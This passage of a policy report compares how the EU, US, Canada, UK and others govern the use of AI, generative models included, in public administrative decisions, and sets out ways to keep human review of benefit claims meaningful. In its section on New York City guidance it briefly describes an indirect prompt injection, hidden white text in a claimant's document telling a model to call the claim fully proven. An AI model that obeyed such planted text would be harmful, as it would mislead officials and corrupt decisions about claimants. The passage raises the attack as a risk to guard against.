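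Officials sometimes reject wrong scores, as Allegheny's child-welfare staff did, so she goes too far in her broader argument that nobody can unsee an AI output and form an independent view. The tower example is more convincing because it does not depend on psychology. If the system fails to detect someone, no agent gets an alert, so there is nothing for a human to review.

The wording of the test also gives agencies less room than they have claimed. The output only has to be "a" principal basis for a decision, so a decision can have several. An official's interview with an applicant and an AI assessment of her documents could both qualify. The agency should therefore do more than point to a human reviewer. It should show that officials have other information and that this information changes outcomes.

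If an agency relies on human review to classify a tool as not high-impact, the memo no longer requires it to test the tool, train its users or offer appeals. The agency may then be unable to tell whether the review that justified the classification works. The European Commission's approach avoids some of this problem by treating human oversight as a duty that follows from classification, though its exemption for summaries brings part of the problem back.

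### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has since revised, binds most federal departments as government policy. It covers technology that assists or replaces human judgement in administrative decisions about people, so having an official sign off on a decision does not by itself exempt a department.

Before using such a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the results. The questions cover the people affected, the data, the type of system and how hard it would be to reverse a wrong decision. The score from the answers, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

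| Level | Score | Typical effect of the decision | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Brief and reversible | Software may decide |
| II | 26–50% | Short-term and probably reversible | Software may decide |
| III | 51–75% | Lasting and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Permanent | A person makes the final decision |

Other duties increase with the impact level. Departments must test for bias, monitor results, give notice that they use automation and tell people how to challenge a decision. At Level II and above, an outside or independent expert must review the system. A general explanation on a website may be enough for a low-impact system, but each refusal at the higher levels must come with its own explanation.

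Grading the duties is more precise than setting one threshold, because a tool with modest effects still carries some of them. But the impact score has a weakness, because it drops by 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risks. A system that originally scored 55% would then fall from Level III to Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. Good safeguards deserve credit, but most of the points depend on the department's own reports, and describing a safeguard on a form does not make a wrong refusal easier to reverse.

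The Canadian test also covers some summaries. A department that used a language model to condense claims for the officials who assess them could hardly deny that the model was assisting their judgement. The three regimes would therefore treat the same tool differently.

| | EU AI Act | US memo M-25-21 | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed high-risk use | Output is a principal basis for a significant decision | System assists or replaces an official's judgement |
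| Human review | Competent people oversee the system | Trained users, fail-safes and review after harm | A person decides at Levels III and IV |
| Remedy | Explanation; ordinary appeal | Human review and appeal, where appropriate | Explanation and existing ways to appeal |
| AI summary of a claim | Probably exempt if neutral and checked | Depends on the agency's view of its influence | Probably covered |
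| Generative AI | Same high-risk test | Same high-impact test | Same impact levels |

### Guidance written for generative AI

None of these three regimes has a separate test for decisions that officials make with generative AI. Governments have mostly addressed the technology's particular risks in staff guidance, which is easier to update than legislation.

New York City has some of the more practical guidance. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *NYC Use Guidance* warns that a model may give different answers to the same question, lose the beginning of a long input or produce answers biased towards pleasing the user. It advises staff to check that a cited document exists and supports the claim, and to test the system again when the supplier updates the model.

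The guidance also covers indirect prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a document change how a model responds. This could matter in a benefits office, because claimants supply many of the documents the model reads. Someone could add white text to a white page with an instruction to describe the claim as fully proven. A rule-based system that compared two numbers would ignore the text, and an official reading the printed page would not see it.

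The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation acknowledges that checking output can take enough work to cancel the expected productivity gain. It therefore wants agencies to consider, before they start, whether they have the staff to check it and whether a simpler tool would work. A housing office following this advice might use ordinary software for the savings limit and keep the language model for searching the manual.

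However, much of the guidance concerns communication with the public. Its examples include meeting notes, talking points, newsletters and chatbots, but not refusals of individual claims. It recommends human review, especially for content that affects the public's rights or services, and suggests a human alternative for people who do not want to deal with AI. Its rules on security are stricter than those on accuracy. Staff must use approved accounts and may not enter sensitive city data into free online tools, whereas they "should" check citations. A city law also requires agencies to report certain AI tools each year.

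Canada's guidance says more about individual decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) refers departments to both the binding directive and a separate guide on generative AI. The generative AI guide is advisory, but it states that the directive also applies when officials use a generative tool to make or inform an administrative decision. It warns that the way these models work can limit a department's ability to ensure transparency, accountability and fairness, and that some suppliers' terms prohibit using their products for high-impact decisions.

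The EU institutions have their own guidance. In 2023 the European Commission told its staff not to enter non-public information into online generative AI tools, copy their output directly into official texts, or rely on them for critical and time-sensitive work. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, published orientations on generative AI in 2024 and revised them in 2025. The orientations only explain existing duties. For example, an institution that uses generative AI for automated decisions must preserve people's rights under data protection law, such as the right to human intervention.

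The UK published a framework for generative AI in 2024 and replaced it a year later with the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government*, which covers AI more generally. One of the Playbook's ten principles is meaningful human control at the right stages. The Playbook also keeps specific advice on generative AI, including a warning against letting it make significant decisions alone. This warning is more cautious than the UK's 2025 data protection Act. The Playbook also covers earlier choices, such as whether a language model suits the task.

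The Playbook is not law, but a British public body cannot always ignore its own guidance. In *Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that the Home Office should have followed its published instructions on missing bank statements in visa applications unless it had a good reason not to. The lawyers who criticised the Home Office's asylum tools made a related argument about government guidance on AI. That argument is harder to make with the Playbook, because the instructions in *Mandalia* specified exactly what officials should do in an applicant's case, while a general principle about human control leaves them much more choice.

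The UK also has a public register of algorithms, based on its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Government policy, not statute, requires central government departments to publish a record for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, with some exemptions. A full record describes how the tool fits into the decision, what people review and how someone can appeal.

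Such a record can help campaigners and lawyers discover a tool they would otherwise have to find through freedom of information requests. It is less useful to an individual because it doesn't show whether the system was used in a particular case. An asylum applicant could read that the Home Office uses AI summaries and still not know whether her caseworker had read one, since the department does not specifically tell applicants.

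## How can a public body keep human review meaningful?

Regulators and governments have published much practical advice on human review since 2025, and they agree on the basics. The reviewer should see the evidence, understand the tool, have enough time and be free to change the outcome before it takes effect. None of this advice is a full procedure for decisions made with a language model, but a housing office could combine the advice into one and follow it for Ana Novak's claim from intake to appeal.

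The most detailed advice comes from data protection authorities. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is a consultation draft with questions for people who design or carry out reviews. The final version was published that July. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the law firm Shoosmiths, explains the legal position to London's councils. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) is a two-page guide to what state agencies should document about human review.

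Public bodies have more advice than evidence on how to keep human review meaningful. *Humans in the Loop*, by LOTI, the technology office that works with London's boroughs, concedes that nobody knows how well human reviewers reduce the risks. The ICO has evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

| Step | What happens | What the office records | Failure it should prevent |
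|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The official sees a list of every document received | Which documents the model read | A document drops out of the case |
| First view | She reads the key originals before any AI output | Her provisional view | The output shapes her judgement |
| Check | She opens the source of each important sentence | Her corrections | Invented or distorted facts |
| Claimant's corrections | The claimant sees the summary | Her reply and what the official did about it | Omissions that only she would notice |
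| Decision | The official reads the whole file before refusing | Her reasons and edits | Signing without judgement |
| Appeal | A different official starts from the originals | Whether the outcome changed, and why | Repeating the first error |

### Intake and the first view

When Novak's claim arrives, the case system should list every document she sent, without relying on the model. The official then sees the brother's letter listed even if the summary omits it. The system could also mark each document the summary does not mention. The marks would show the official where to look, though some marked documents, such as a tenancy agreement, may not need mentioning. The published guidance does not include this safeguard, so an office would have to test it.

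The official should then form a provisional view before she sees the model's output. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns about anchoring, where the first thing people see influences what they conclude later. An official who first reads that a claimant is a potential fraudster may interpret everything else with that in mind. In Novak's case, she could look at the claim form, the bank statements and the letter, and note that the savings exceed the limit unless the deposit is a loan. The system would show her the summary or draft only after she had done this.

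The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of radiology, where some hospitals encourage doctors to judge a scan before they see the software's assessment. This can reduce automation bias, but neither the EDPS nor the Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends it for every case. The EDPS wants auditors to examine which order works better, and the Dutch authority suggests that reviewers decide several cases first so that the organisation can compare their decisions with the algorithm's. Even after forming their own view, the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study often gave way to a wrong answer that seemed to have a source.

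Reading the evidence first also takes time that the summary was supposed to save. An office could require this step only for claims where the form already shows a problem, such as savings above the limit, and for a random share of the rest.

### Checking the output against the file

Every sentence in a summary or draft should link to the passage it relies on, unlike in the Home Office's pilot. The State of Oregon recommends clear citations and traceable sources. For low-risk internal uses, it asks the reviewer to scan the output and verify the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts, thresholds and policy references. In Novak's case, these would include the €6,200 deposit, the €5,000 limit and the section of the manual on loans. The official has to read each linked passage, because a working link only proves that the passage exists.

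Links help reviewers catch fabricated and distorted facts but not omissions, since every sentence in a summary can be true and correctly linked even if the summary leaves out the brother's letter. The low-risk check is therefore too weak for a benefit refusal. Oregon requires more detailed review for higher-risk uses but leaves agencies to decide what that review involves.

Asking the model to explain its output can make a reviewer's decisions worse. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression with the help of software. Their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. A link to the source is safer because it leads to evidence that the model did not write. The interface should show the original passage beside the sentence it supports.

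The EDPS also wants systems to display confidence scores. These are more useful for a scoring system than for a language model, because a fluent summary could get a high confidence score and still leave out the letter.

### Letting the claimant correct the summary

Before deciding, the city could send Novak the one-page summary, tell her that a model wrote it and give her ten days to correct it. She knows what she sent, so she is the most likely to notice if the summary leaves something out. If the city already has to hear her before refusing, it can invite her corrections and her response to the proposed refusal in one letter. The official would then record her corrections and how they affected the decision.

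Existing guidance doesn't go this far for decisions that officials make. In its draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to explain which factors contributed to a decision and to let the person supply information the organisation missed. But the draft guidance covers only solely automated decisions, and the person responds after the decision is made. Shoosmiths points to a broader right under British law to object when a public authority uses your personal data for a public task. The authority then has to stop unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds or needs the data for legal claims. If a resident tells a council that an AI output is wrong, the council should therefore work out whether she is asking for a review or objecting, because a clerk who files her message as general feedback could overlook a legal duty.

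Showing people the summary has drawbacks. Some claimants are ill, have no fixed address or cannot read the language well, so the office should not treat silence as agreement. In a fraud inquiry, it may have to withhold part of the text. Ten days is also a long wait for someone behind on her rent, although the city could skip this step when it is about to grant her claim in full.

### Stricter review for refusals

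An official who is about to refuse a claim should read the whole file, including the original documents, because a wrong refusal leaves the claimant without money and makes her responsible for finding the error and appealing. The city bears most of the cost when it grants a claim by mistake, and it has the records to look for the error itself.

The EDPS is stricter and recommends that more than one person independently check any decision with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. Taken literally, this would cover every housing benefit decision, because approving a claim has a legal effect too. But the EDPS's examples are disciplinary proceedings and the withdrawal of funds, which both go against the person concerned, so having a second official check only refusals seems a fair compromise.

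The stricter review should also cover partial awards, cuts and demands for repayment. It should depend on the outcome the official intends to issue, not on the model's recommendation. Otherwise, a refusal that the model had not suggested would not get the stricter review. Approvals still need some checking, because an overpaid claimant may later have to repay the money.

The European Data Protection Supervisor says a second official can either review the first official's decision or assess the case without knowing the first official's opinion. Separate assessment takes more work but prevents the first opinion from influencing the second. Either way, the second official should start from the original documents, because two people who read the same incomplete summary are likely to make the same mistake. The office also needs a rule for settling disagreements.

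### Authority and protected time

Officials who have the power to change an output may still be afraid to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups. Advisers could override it but rarely did. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that advisers had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the staff handbook included a warning that the system recorded every change, and a trainer told advisers they would have to explain corrections to the ministry.

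If officials have to explain only their departures from an AI draft, agreeing with it is less work. A housing office can avoid part of this problem by asking officials for a short reason whether they follow the draft or depart from it.

Targets can undermine human review. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

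The EDPS recommends protecting reviewers' time by setting a maximum workload per shift and giving them no other tasks during review. It doesn't suggest a number of cases, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority thinks no single time limit would suit every context. The Dutch authority advises organisations to test the process with reviewers before launch and measure how long they need. The housing office could time its officials on past files, including difficult ones, and set caseloads accordingly. When staff leave, it should reduce the caseload rather than the minutes per case.

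The guidance differs most on responsibility. Oregon wants each reviewer to be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." LOTI suggests that it may be unfair to hold frontline staff liable for checking AI, and the EDPS wants failures to lead to a review of their causes instead of a search for a scapegoat. These positions are compatible if each reviewer is responsible for how they examined the case and the public body is responsible for the tool, the training and the caseload. Shoosmiths infers from British data protection law that organisations have an active duty to train reviewers and assess the quality of their work.

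### Records and appeals

For each case, the office should keep the model's version, the instructions and documents it received, and its full output. It should also keep the official's first view, her edits and her reasons. A tribunal could then compare the draft with the signed letter and see what she contributed.

Oregon accepts less, treating a review log as optional and saying that signing a document or closing a ticket is enough in many cases. That may be adequate for an internal memo, but a signature on Novak's refusal would not show whether anyone had opened her file. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), also a draft, advises organisations to record how a human was involved in the decision.

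The system could also log which documents an official opened and for how long. These logs are useful evidence, although an official may open a document without reading it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. The office should therefore tell staff what it collects and use the logs mainly to find unrealistic caseloads, not to rank people.

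If Novak appeals within the office, a different official should decide, again starting from the originals. The ICO's draft safeguards for automated decisions are a good model. Under these, the reviewer should have all the original facts and any new evidence, and the organisation has one month to respond, or up to three if the case is complex. The organisation should also track how often reviews change decisions, since frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system.

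Shoosmiths raises the unsettled question of whether human review requires a person to make the decision again, or whether it is enough to rerun the software with data that a person has checked. Rerunning a language model would be a poor remedy, because a second run can give a different answer by chance. The ICO's draft supports the first reading, since it describes a human who looks at the decision and can change it.

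### The arithmetic of review

If a tool produces N outputs, a share e of them are flawed, and reviewers catch a share d of the flawed ones, then they miss N × e × (1 − d) flawed outputs. Suppose the city handles 10,000 claims a year and 10% of its AI summaries, or 1,000, are flawed. A quick check that catches 30% of these would miss 700, while a careful check that catches 80% would miss 200. Some of the missed flaws will not change the result, but an official will have decided each of those cases with false or incomplete information in front of her.

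Careful checking takes longer. Suppose the tool saves 20 minutes per claim before anyone checks its output, and correcting each flaw takes 30 minutes. These figures are invented, and an office would have to measure its own.

| | Quick check | Careful check |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time per claim | 3 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Flawed outputs caught | 300 | 800 |
| Flawed outputs that survive | 700 | 200 |
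| Correction time, averaged over all claims | 0.9 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Time still saved per claim | 16.1 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| Time still saved per year | 2,683 hours | 933 hours |

The careful check would use up all the time saved if it took 17.6 minutes instead of 12. It takes 1,750 hours more than the quick check and catches 500 more flaws, or one for every 3.5 extra hours. An appeal could easily take the city longer than that. But many people never appeal, and in those cases the claimant bears the consequences, so the city's time records will understate the value of careful checking.

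Critics of strict review argue that full checking defeats the purpose of the tool. They are partly right, especially about summaries. If officials have to read every original, a summary can help them navigate the file but can't spare them the reading. But if a tool saves time only when officials skip the evidence, the faster decisions are also worse ones.

But the office does not have to check every claim equally closely. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 claims are set to be refused, and flaws are equally common among refusals and grants. If officials check the refusals carefully and the grants quickly, the city still saves 2,158 hours, about 80% of what it would save with quick checks alone. The number of flawed outputs left among the refusals falls from 210 to 60. Another 490 remain among the grants, where they usually do less harm to the claimant.

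Under this arrangement, a three-minute look at a grant might not legally count as meaningful involvement. The ICO expects reviewers to meet its criteria in every decision about a person, including by considering the relevant data, and does not accept occasional spot checks. The safest course would be to treat those grants as solely automated. In the UK, that means providing the four safeguards and meeting stricter conditions for sensitive data, and in the EU it means having a law that authorises such decisions. Oregon does accept sampling for repetitive work such as using AI to read scanned text. That is reasonable for most documents, but a misread digit in a bank balance could decide a claim.

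If even selective checking uses up the time saved, the office should not use the tool for this task. The EDPS similarly advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. The city could still use the model to search the manual.

A more accurate model helps, but less than its error rate suggests if reviewers become less careful. For example, if 10% of 10,000 outputs are flawed and reviewers catch 80% of those, 200 flawed outputs get through. If a better model lowers the flawed share to 2% but reviewers catch only 10% of those, 180 still get through.

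### Why override rates mislead

The override rate, the share of outputs that officials change, is the easiest figure to collect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final Dutch guidance includes it among the metrics for monitoring. The earlier draft described it as a starting point for further investigation, and it can't support much more than that. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether police were deferring to the system or the system was usually right.

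In a simple example, two offices each receive 10,000 drafts, of which 1,000 are flawed, and each changes 1,000 of them.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts changed | 800 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Correct drafts changed | 200 of 9,000 | 900 of 9,000 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |

Office B does no better than picking drafts at random, yet its override rate is identical. A falling rate is also ambiguous, because the model may have improved or the officials may have stopped checking. Managers who set a target for overrides would probably get more cosmetic edits. The EDPS therefore lists the error detection rate as well as override frequency. To calculate that rate, an office has to find out which outputs were flawed, including the ones nobody changed.

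### Blind samples that count omissions

A public body can test whether its human review works by drawing decided cases at random and giving them to a checker who had no part in them. The checker should read the original file first and list the facts that could affect the outcome, because a checker who starts from the model's summary will tend to verify what it says and miss what it leaves out. She should then compare her list with the summary and the final decision, without knowing which official handled the case. She should count invented, distorted and missing facts separately, and note whether each could have changed the result.

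A second checker should repeat some of the first checker's work, because people disagree about what counts as a flaw. The Home Office's specialists seem to have disagreed about this.

The sample size depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a flaw rate p and a margin of error m, the usual formula at 95% confidence is n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m². If p is 10%, the office needs 3,458 cases for a margin of one percentage point, 865 for two points and 139 for five. If there are only 10,000 outputs, the finite population correction reduces the 865 to about 796.

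The EDPS gives 10% of all logs as an example sampling rate and says the sample should include both positive and negative outcomes. But a fixed percentage is a poor guide to precision. An office with 500 cases would check 50 and have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, while an office with 200,000 would check 20,000, far more than it needs for an overall estimate.

An overall flaw rate can also hide problems in small groups. If 5% of claimants need an interpreter, a random sample of 865 includes about 43 of them, enough to estimate their flaw rate to within nine points at best. The office should sample extra cases from such groups and report them separately. At half an hour per file, checking 865 cases takes about 430 hours, which the city could cover from the 2,158 hours it saves in the example.

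Sampling cannot replace review of individual cases. As the EDPS points out, sampling happens after the decisions have taken effect, and someone whose case is not sampled does not benefit until the office corrects the underlying problem.

The same sample can measure how well officials review. If 10% of outputs are flawed, a sample of 865 cases will contain about 87 flawed ones, and the office can count how many of those officials caught. But if the model improves and only 1% are flawed, the sample will contain about nine, too few to measure reliably how often officials catch flaws.

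### Tests with planted errors

When real errors are rare, an office can plant deliberate ones. The Dutch Data Protection Authority compares this to mystery shopping, and the EDPS recommends it where testing would not harm individuals or reviewers' performance. Airport security software does something similar, inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable times and immediately telling the screener whether she found them. The EDPS considers this a good way to keep people attentive when real threats are rare.

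The method may not work as well in a benefits office. A screener looks at each bag briefly, while an official might need 20 minutes for a file, so reviewing 50 planted files would take about 17 hours. The method's success with X-rays also does not show that it would help anyone notice a missing letter.

When the office tests reviewers with planted errors, it should use invented claimants and make sure that their files never lead to a real payment or letter. It can copy the kinds of errors that its blind samples have found, because obvious mistakes would make reviewers look better than they are. Many of the planted errors should be omissions. The test should also include files without errors, because otherwise an official who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

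If officials catch 40 of 50 errors planted in case files, their true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a careful office from a careless one, but not to judge an official who saw only two of the files.

### When to suspend the tool

The EDPS wants reviewers to have the authority to "stop the line", meaning that they can halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. It does not set any thresholds. A public body should choose its own before launch, when it has no results to defend. The city could suspend its tool if:

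- its blind sample does not show that the flaw rate is below an agreed limit;
- officials catch too few planted errors;
- the model repeatedly cites rules that do not exist;
- the supplier changes the model and the city has not tested it again;
- officials have less time per case than they had in the tests.

The first condition puts the burden of proof on the city. Suppose its limit is 10% and it finds flaws in 104 of 865 sampled outputs, or 12%. The true rate is probably between 10% and 14%, so the city has to stop using the tool, whereas a rule that required clear proof of a breach might let it continue. If it found only 69 flawed outputs, it could keep using the tool, because the true rate would probably be between 6% and just under 10%. A small office may never have enough cases to meet this test. It could pool its results with other offices that use the same tool in the same way, or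 limit the tool to tasks where flaws do little harm.

The EDPS advises organisations to reassess human oversight whenever they update a system, because reviewers' earlier training may no longer apply. For example, officials who have learned that a model confuses dates may not notice that the new version gets dates right but leaves out letters.

After suspending the tool, the city should use its records to find earlier decisions that relied on the faulty version, starting with refusals. It also needs officials who can still decide claims without AI. The EDPS and the Dutch Data Protection Authority recommend that reviewers regularly make decisions unaided, which maintains their skills and gives the office a standard for comparison.

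Staffing may be the harder problem. If the city checks refusals carefully and grants quickly, as in the example, it would lose savings of 2,158 hours a year by suspending the tool. That is about 42 hours a week, roughly the work of one full-time official. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead* says a human must always be able to control an automated process. A city that has cut that official's post will find it harder to switch the tool off, even when its own conditions require it.

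## Should generative AI have its own rules?

A housing office can choose to check AI output carefully, but only lawmakers can require every public body to do so. They also have to decide whether to single out language models. Some lawyers want the same rules for all software, while others want stricter rules for generative AI because nobody can fully reconstruct how it reached a result. Some scholars would reserve certain decisions for people, however accurate machines become. Others would let AI decide wherever it does at least as well as officials. Several of the people discussed below combine parts of these positions.

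### The same rules for all software

One argument for technology-neutral rules is that a wrong decision does the same harm to the person affected, whatever technology was used. If Ana Novak wrongly loses her housing benefit, she owes the same rent whether the mistake came from a spreadsheet or a language model. The Human Technology Institute (2025), an Australian research centre, recommended a technology-neutral approach when the federal government asked how to regulate automated decisions.

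The government was asking because of Robodebt, which is still the best evidence for this position. From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia used an automated process to find people it had supposedly overpaid in benefits. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the software spread a person's income from tax records evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported for each fortnight. If they did not explain the difference, the government demanded repayment.

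This method fails for anyone with irregular earnings. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the second half. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 of income in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefit. In fact she earned nothing in those months and reported that correctly.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Justice Beach referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts. In June 2026 he approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of the refunds and an earlier A$112 million settlement. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government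 at more than A$2.4 billion, more than it had tried to collect.

Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26, so a law that covered only generative AI would have missed it. The formula was easy to check, but that was not enough to protect people. The scheme continued even though a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging and the government had legal advice that it was unlawful.

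Australia has since had to deal with another unlawful method of calculating welfare debts. It affected almost three million people and debts worth A$4.31 billion, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025). The method would be unlawful whether an employee or a computer did the calculation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended one consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Agencies would have to explain in plain language how they use automation, offer a clear path to review and let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms. A public body would audit the systems. None of these requirements is specific to AI. Parliament has not yet enacted such a framework. Kate Chaney introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) as a private member in September to try to provide one. Australia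 does have a narrower rule that is also not limited to AI. Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), any automated system that makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority.

Rules that cover only AI can also mislead the public. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes a review of 23 Australian agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so. One regulator stated publicly that it did not use AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may have been accurate, because a fee calculator need not be AI, but a reader could easily have concluded that people made all the regulator's decisions.

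However, one rule for all software can protect people unequally, because different systems fail in different ways. An expert could have found the flaw in Robodebt's formula in minutes if the government had published it at the start. But even if Novak's city published every number inside its language model, nobody could work out from them why it had refused her claim.

Supporters of neutral rules can reply that a law should require results, such as a record of the facts behind each decision, and leave the techniques to guidance. Austria's new law works roughly like this, because its stricter expectations for AI are only in the explanatory notes. But supporters who make this reply accept that generative AI needs some rules of its own, and only move them into guidance, where Novak might not be able to enforce them.

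### Stricter rules for generative AI

In the Austrian debate, the member of parliament Veit Dengler wanted generative AI to be treated separately. The best legal argument for his view is that duties to keep records and give reasons assume that someone can reconstruct how a decision was made. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that the reasons behind an advanced model's decision exist, if at all, in patterns of activity that people cannot yet interpret. An ordinary case file does not capture these patterns, so Caputo wants a new kind of record.

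Galetta and Hofmann reach a similar conclusion about EU law in *Evolving AI-based Automation* (2023). In France, people have a right to ask which criteria an algorithm used and how it weighted them. Galetta and Hofmann find the early experience with this right disappointing, because the details of a system may not help anyone understand an individual decision. They expect even less from such a right with language models, because the source code does not reveal how a model reached a particular result.

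Galetta and Hofmann therefore want fuller reasons for a decision made with AI than for an ordinary one. The public body should state which information the system used, how it processed that information and how the output influenced the decision. In Novak's case, the refusal would list the documents the model had processed. She still would not know how much each one had affected the output, but she could see if her brother's letter was missing.

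Galetta and Hofmann also discuss a 2022 judgment on airline passenger data in Belgium. The CJEU wrote that where the law requires criteria fixed in advance, authorities may not use self-learning systems that can change those criteria without human review. Galetta and Hofmann do not read this as a ban on machine learning, but they think the judges might be similarly critical of language models. The comparison is imperfect, because a language model does not retrain itself while an office uses a fixed version. But nobody wrote down the model's criteria in advance, so a court could have the same difficulty checking them against the law.

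Stricter rules for generative AI would be a poor way to target software that nobody can explain. Complex scoring systems can be just as opaque, so a city could avoid the rules by replacing its language model with one. The rules would also cover a model that only finds the right page of a manual, even though this use creates far less risk.

Lawmakers could instead attach the stricter duties to any system if nobody can reconstruct how it reached a particular result. This rule would cover language models today, but would stop covering them if researchers learned to read their reasoning reliably. Many supporters of neutral rules could accept this wording. A few risks would still need specific rules, because only generated text can cite a case that does not exist. A duty to check every citation against its source makes sense for a draft refusal, but not for a risk score, which contains no citations.

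### Decisions reserved to people

A humanity reserve is a set of public decisions that the law keeps for people even if machines would make them more accurately. Nešpor, Jareš and Klimentová (2026), in *AI and Public Administration*, recommend a narrow reserve for the Czech Republic, limited to functions that officials may not delegate. They do not list these functions, so the hardest part of the proposal remains unresolved. Elsewhere they accept full automation under strict conditions, including verifiable rules, reasons for each decision, a named official who remains responsible and a guaranteed right to human review. They would start with benefits that the law calculates by formula.

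The main argument for reserving some decisions for humans, made by Nešpor and colleagues, rests on democratic legitimacy and accountability rather than accuracy. A court can question an official who refuses someone asylum, and her superiors can discipline her, but nobody can do either to a model.

The best-known critique of this idea is by the American law professor Aziz Huq. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, begins with a case that seems to support such a right. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq then considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision:

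- People might be more accurate than machines across the whole population.
- The person affected has an interest in taking part and giving her own reasons.
- A machine might not consider her individually or offer reasoned judgments.
- Machine decisions might harm society more widely, for example by shifting power.

He concludes that none of these justifies a general right. On accuracy, he mentions Flint, Michigan, which had an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city dropped it under community pressure, and the people who took over found far fewer defective pipes. On reasons, he points out that officials often give none, for example when police stop someone in the street.

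Huq also disputes that human decisions respect people more. *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay by the law professor Cary Coglianese in *The Regulatory Review*, quotes him on this at length. A claimant may find it humiliating to have a hurried official, a powerful stranger, judge her flaws, and the official may dislike her. A decision by an impersonal machine may therefore be better for her dignity.

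Huq would give people a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. The tool would have to perform well and respect due process, privacy and equality. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* extends this argument to appeals. If most people who challenge low grades are wealthy parents whose children deserved those grades, human reviewers may add errors by raising them. Reviewers should therefore examine the tool's overall performance as well as individual cases.

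However, good overall performance is not enough for someone like Novak. The law entitles her to housing benefit if she meets the conditions. If she meets them and the city rejects her claim because a well-calibrated tool made an error, the city has still denied her a legal right, and improving the tool later will not help her pay the rent she owes now.

Huq's critique is also weaker against reserving a few decisions for people than against a general right to a human decision. He would himself leave people to make ethical or morally charged judgements, and decisions where machines have no suitable outcome to predict. And he was writing about machine learning that predicts outcomes, before governments had models that write reasons.

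Reserving decisions for officials leads to more errors if officials decide less accurately than a model would. Suppose officials get 10% of 10,000 asylum claims wrong and a model would get 6% wrong. Reserving those claims for officials would then lead to 400 more wrong decisions. Supporters of reserving decisions can reply that officials could avoid some of these errors by using the model as an aid.

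But if officials rely too heavily on the model, the reserve exists only in law. Galetta and Hofmann call this a *trompe-l'oeil* effect, after paintings that trick the eye. An official who has no time to search the databases by hand can seldom justify departing from the system's result, even though the decision is legally hers.

### A performance standard

Coglianese draws a more positive conclusion from Huq's critique. He argues that public bodies should ask whether a person or a machine makes the better decision, and thinks people may one day demand machine decisions. Under a performance standard, a public body could use AI once it had shown that the system was at least as accurate and fair as the officials who would otherwise decide.

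Supporters of this standard point out that delay harms people too. If Novak is behind on her rent, a correct decision today would help her more than the same decision in three months. EU law recognises people's right to have their affairs handled within a reasonable time. Galetta and Hofmann quote an adviser to the CJEU who wrote that "slow administration is bad administration", and they argue that public bodies might sometimes even have to automate to meet their legal duties. They report that Norway had already automated most of its decisions on housing benefit applications.

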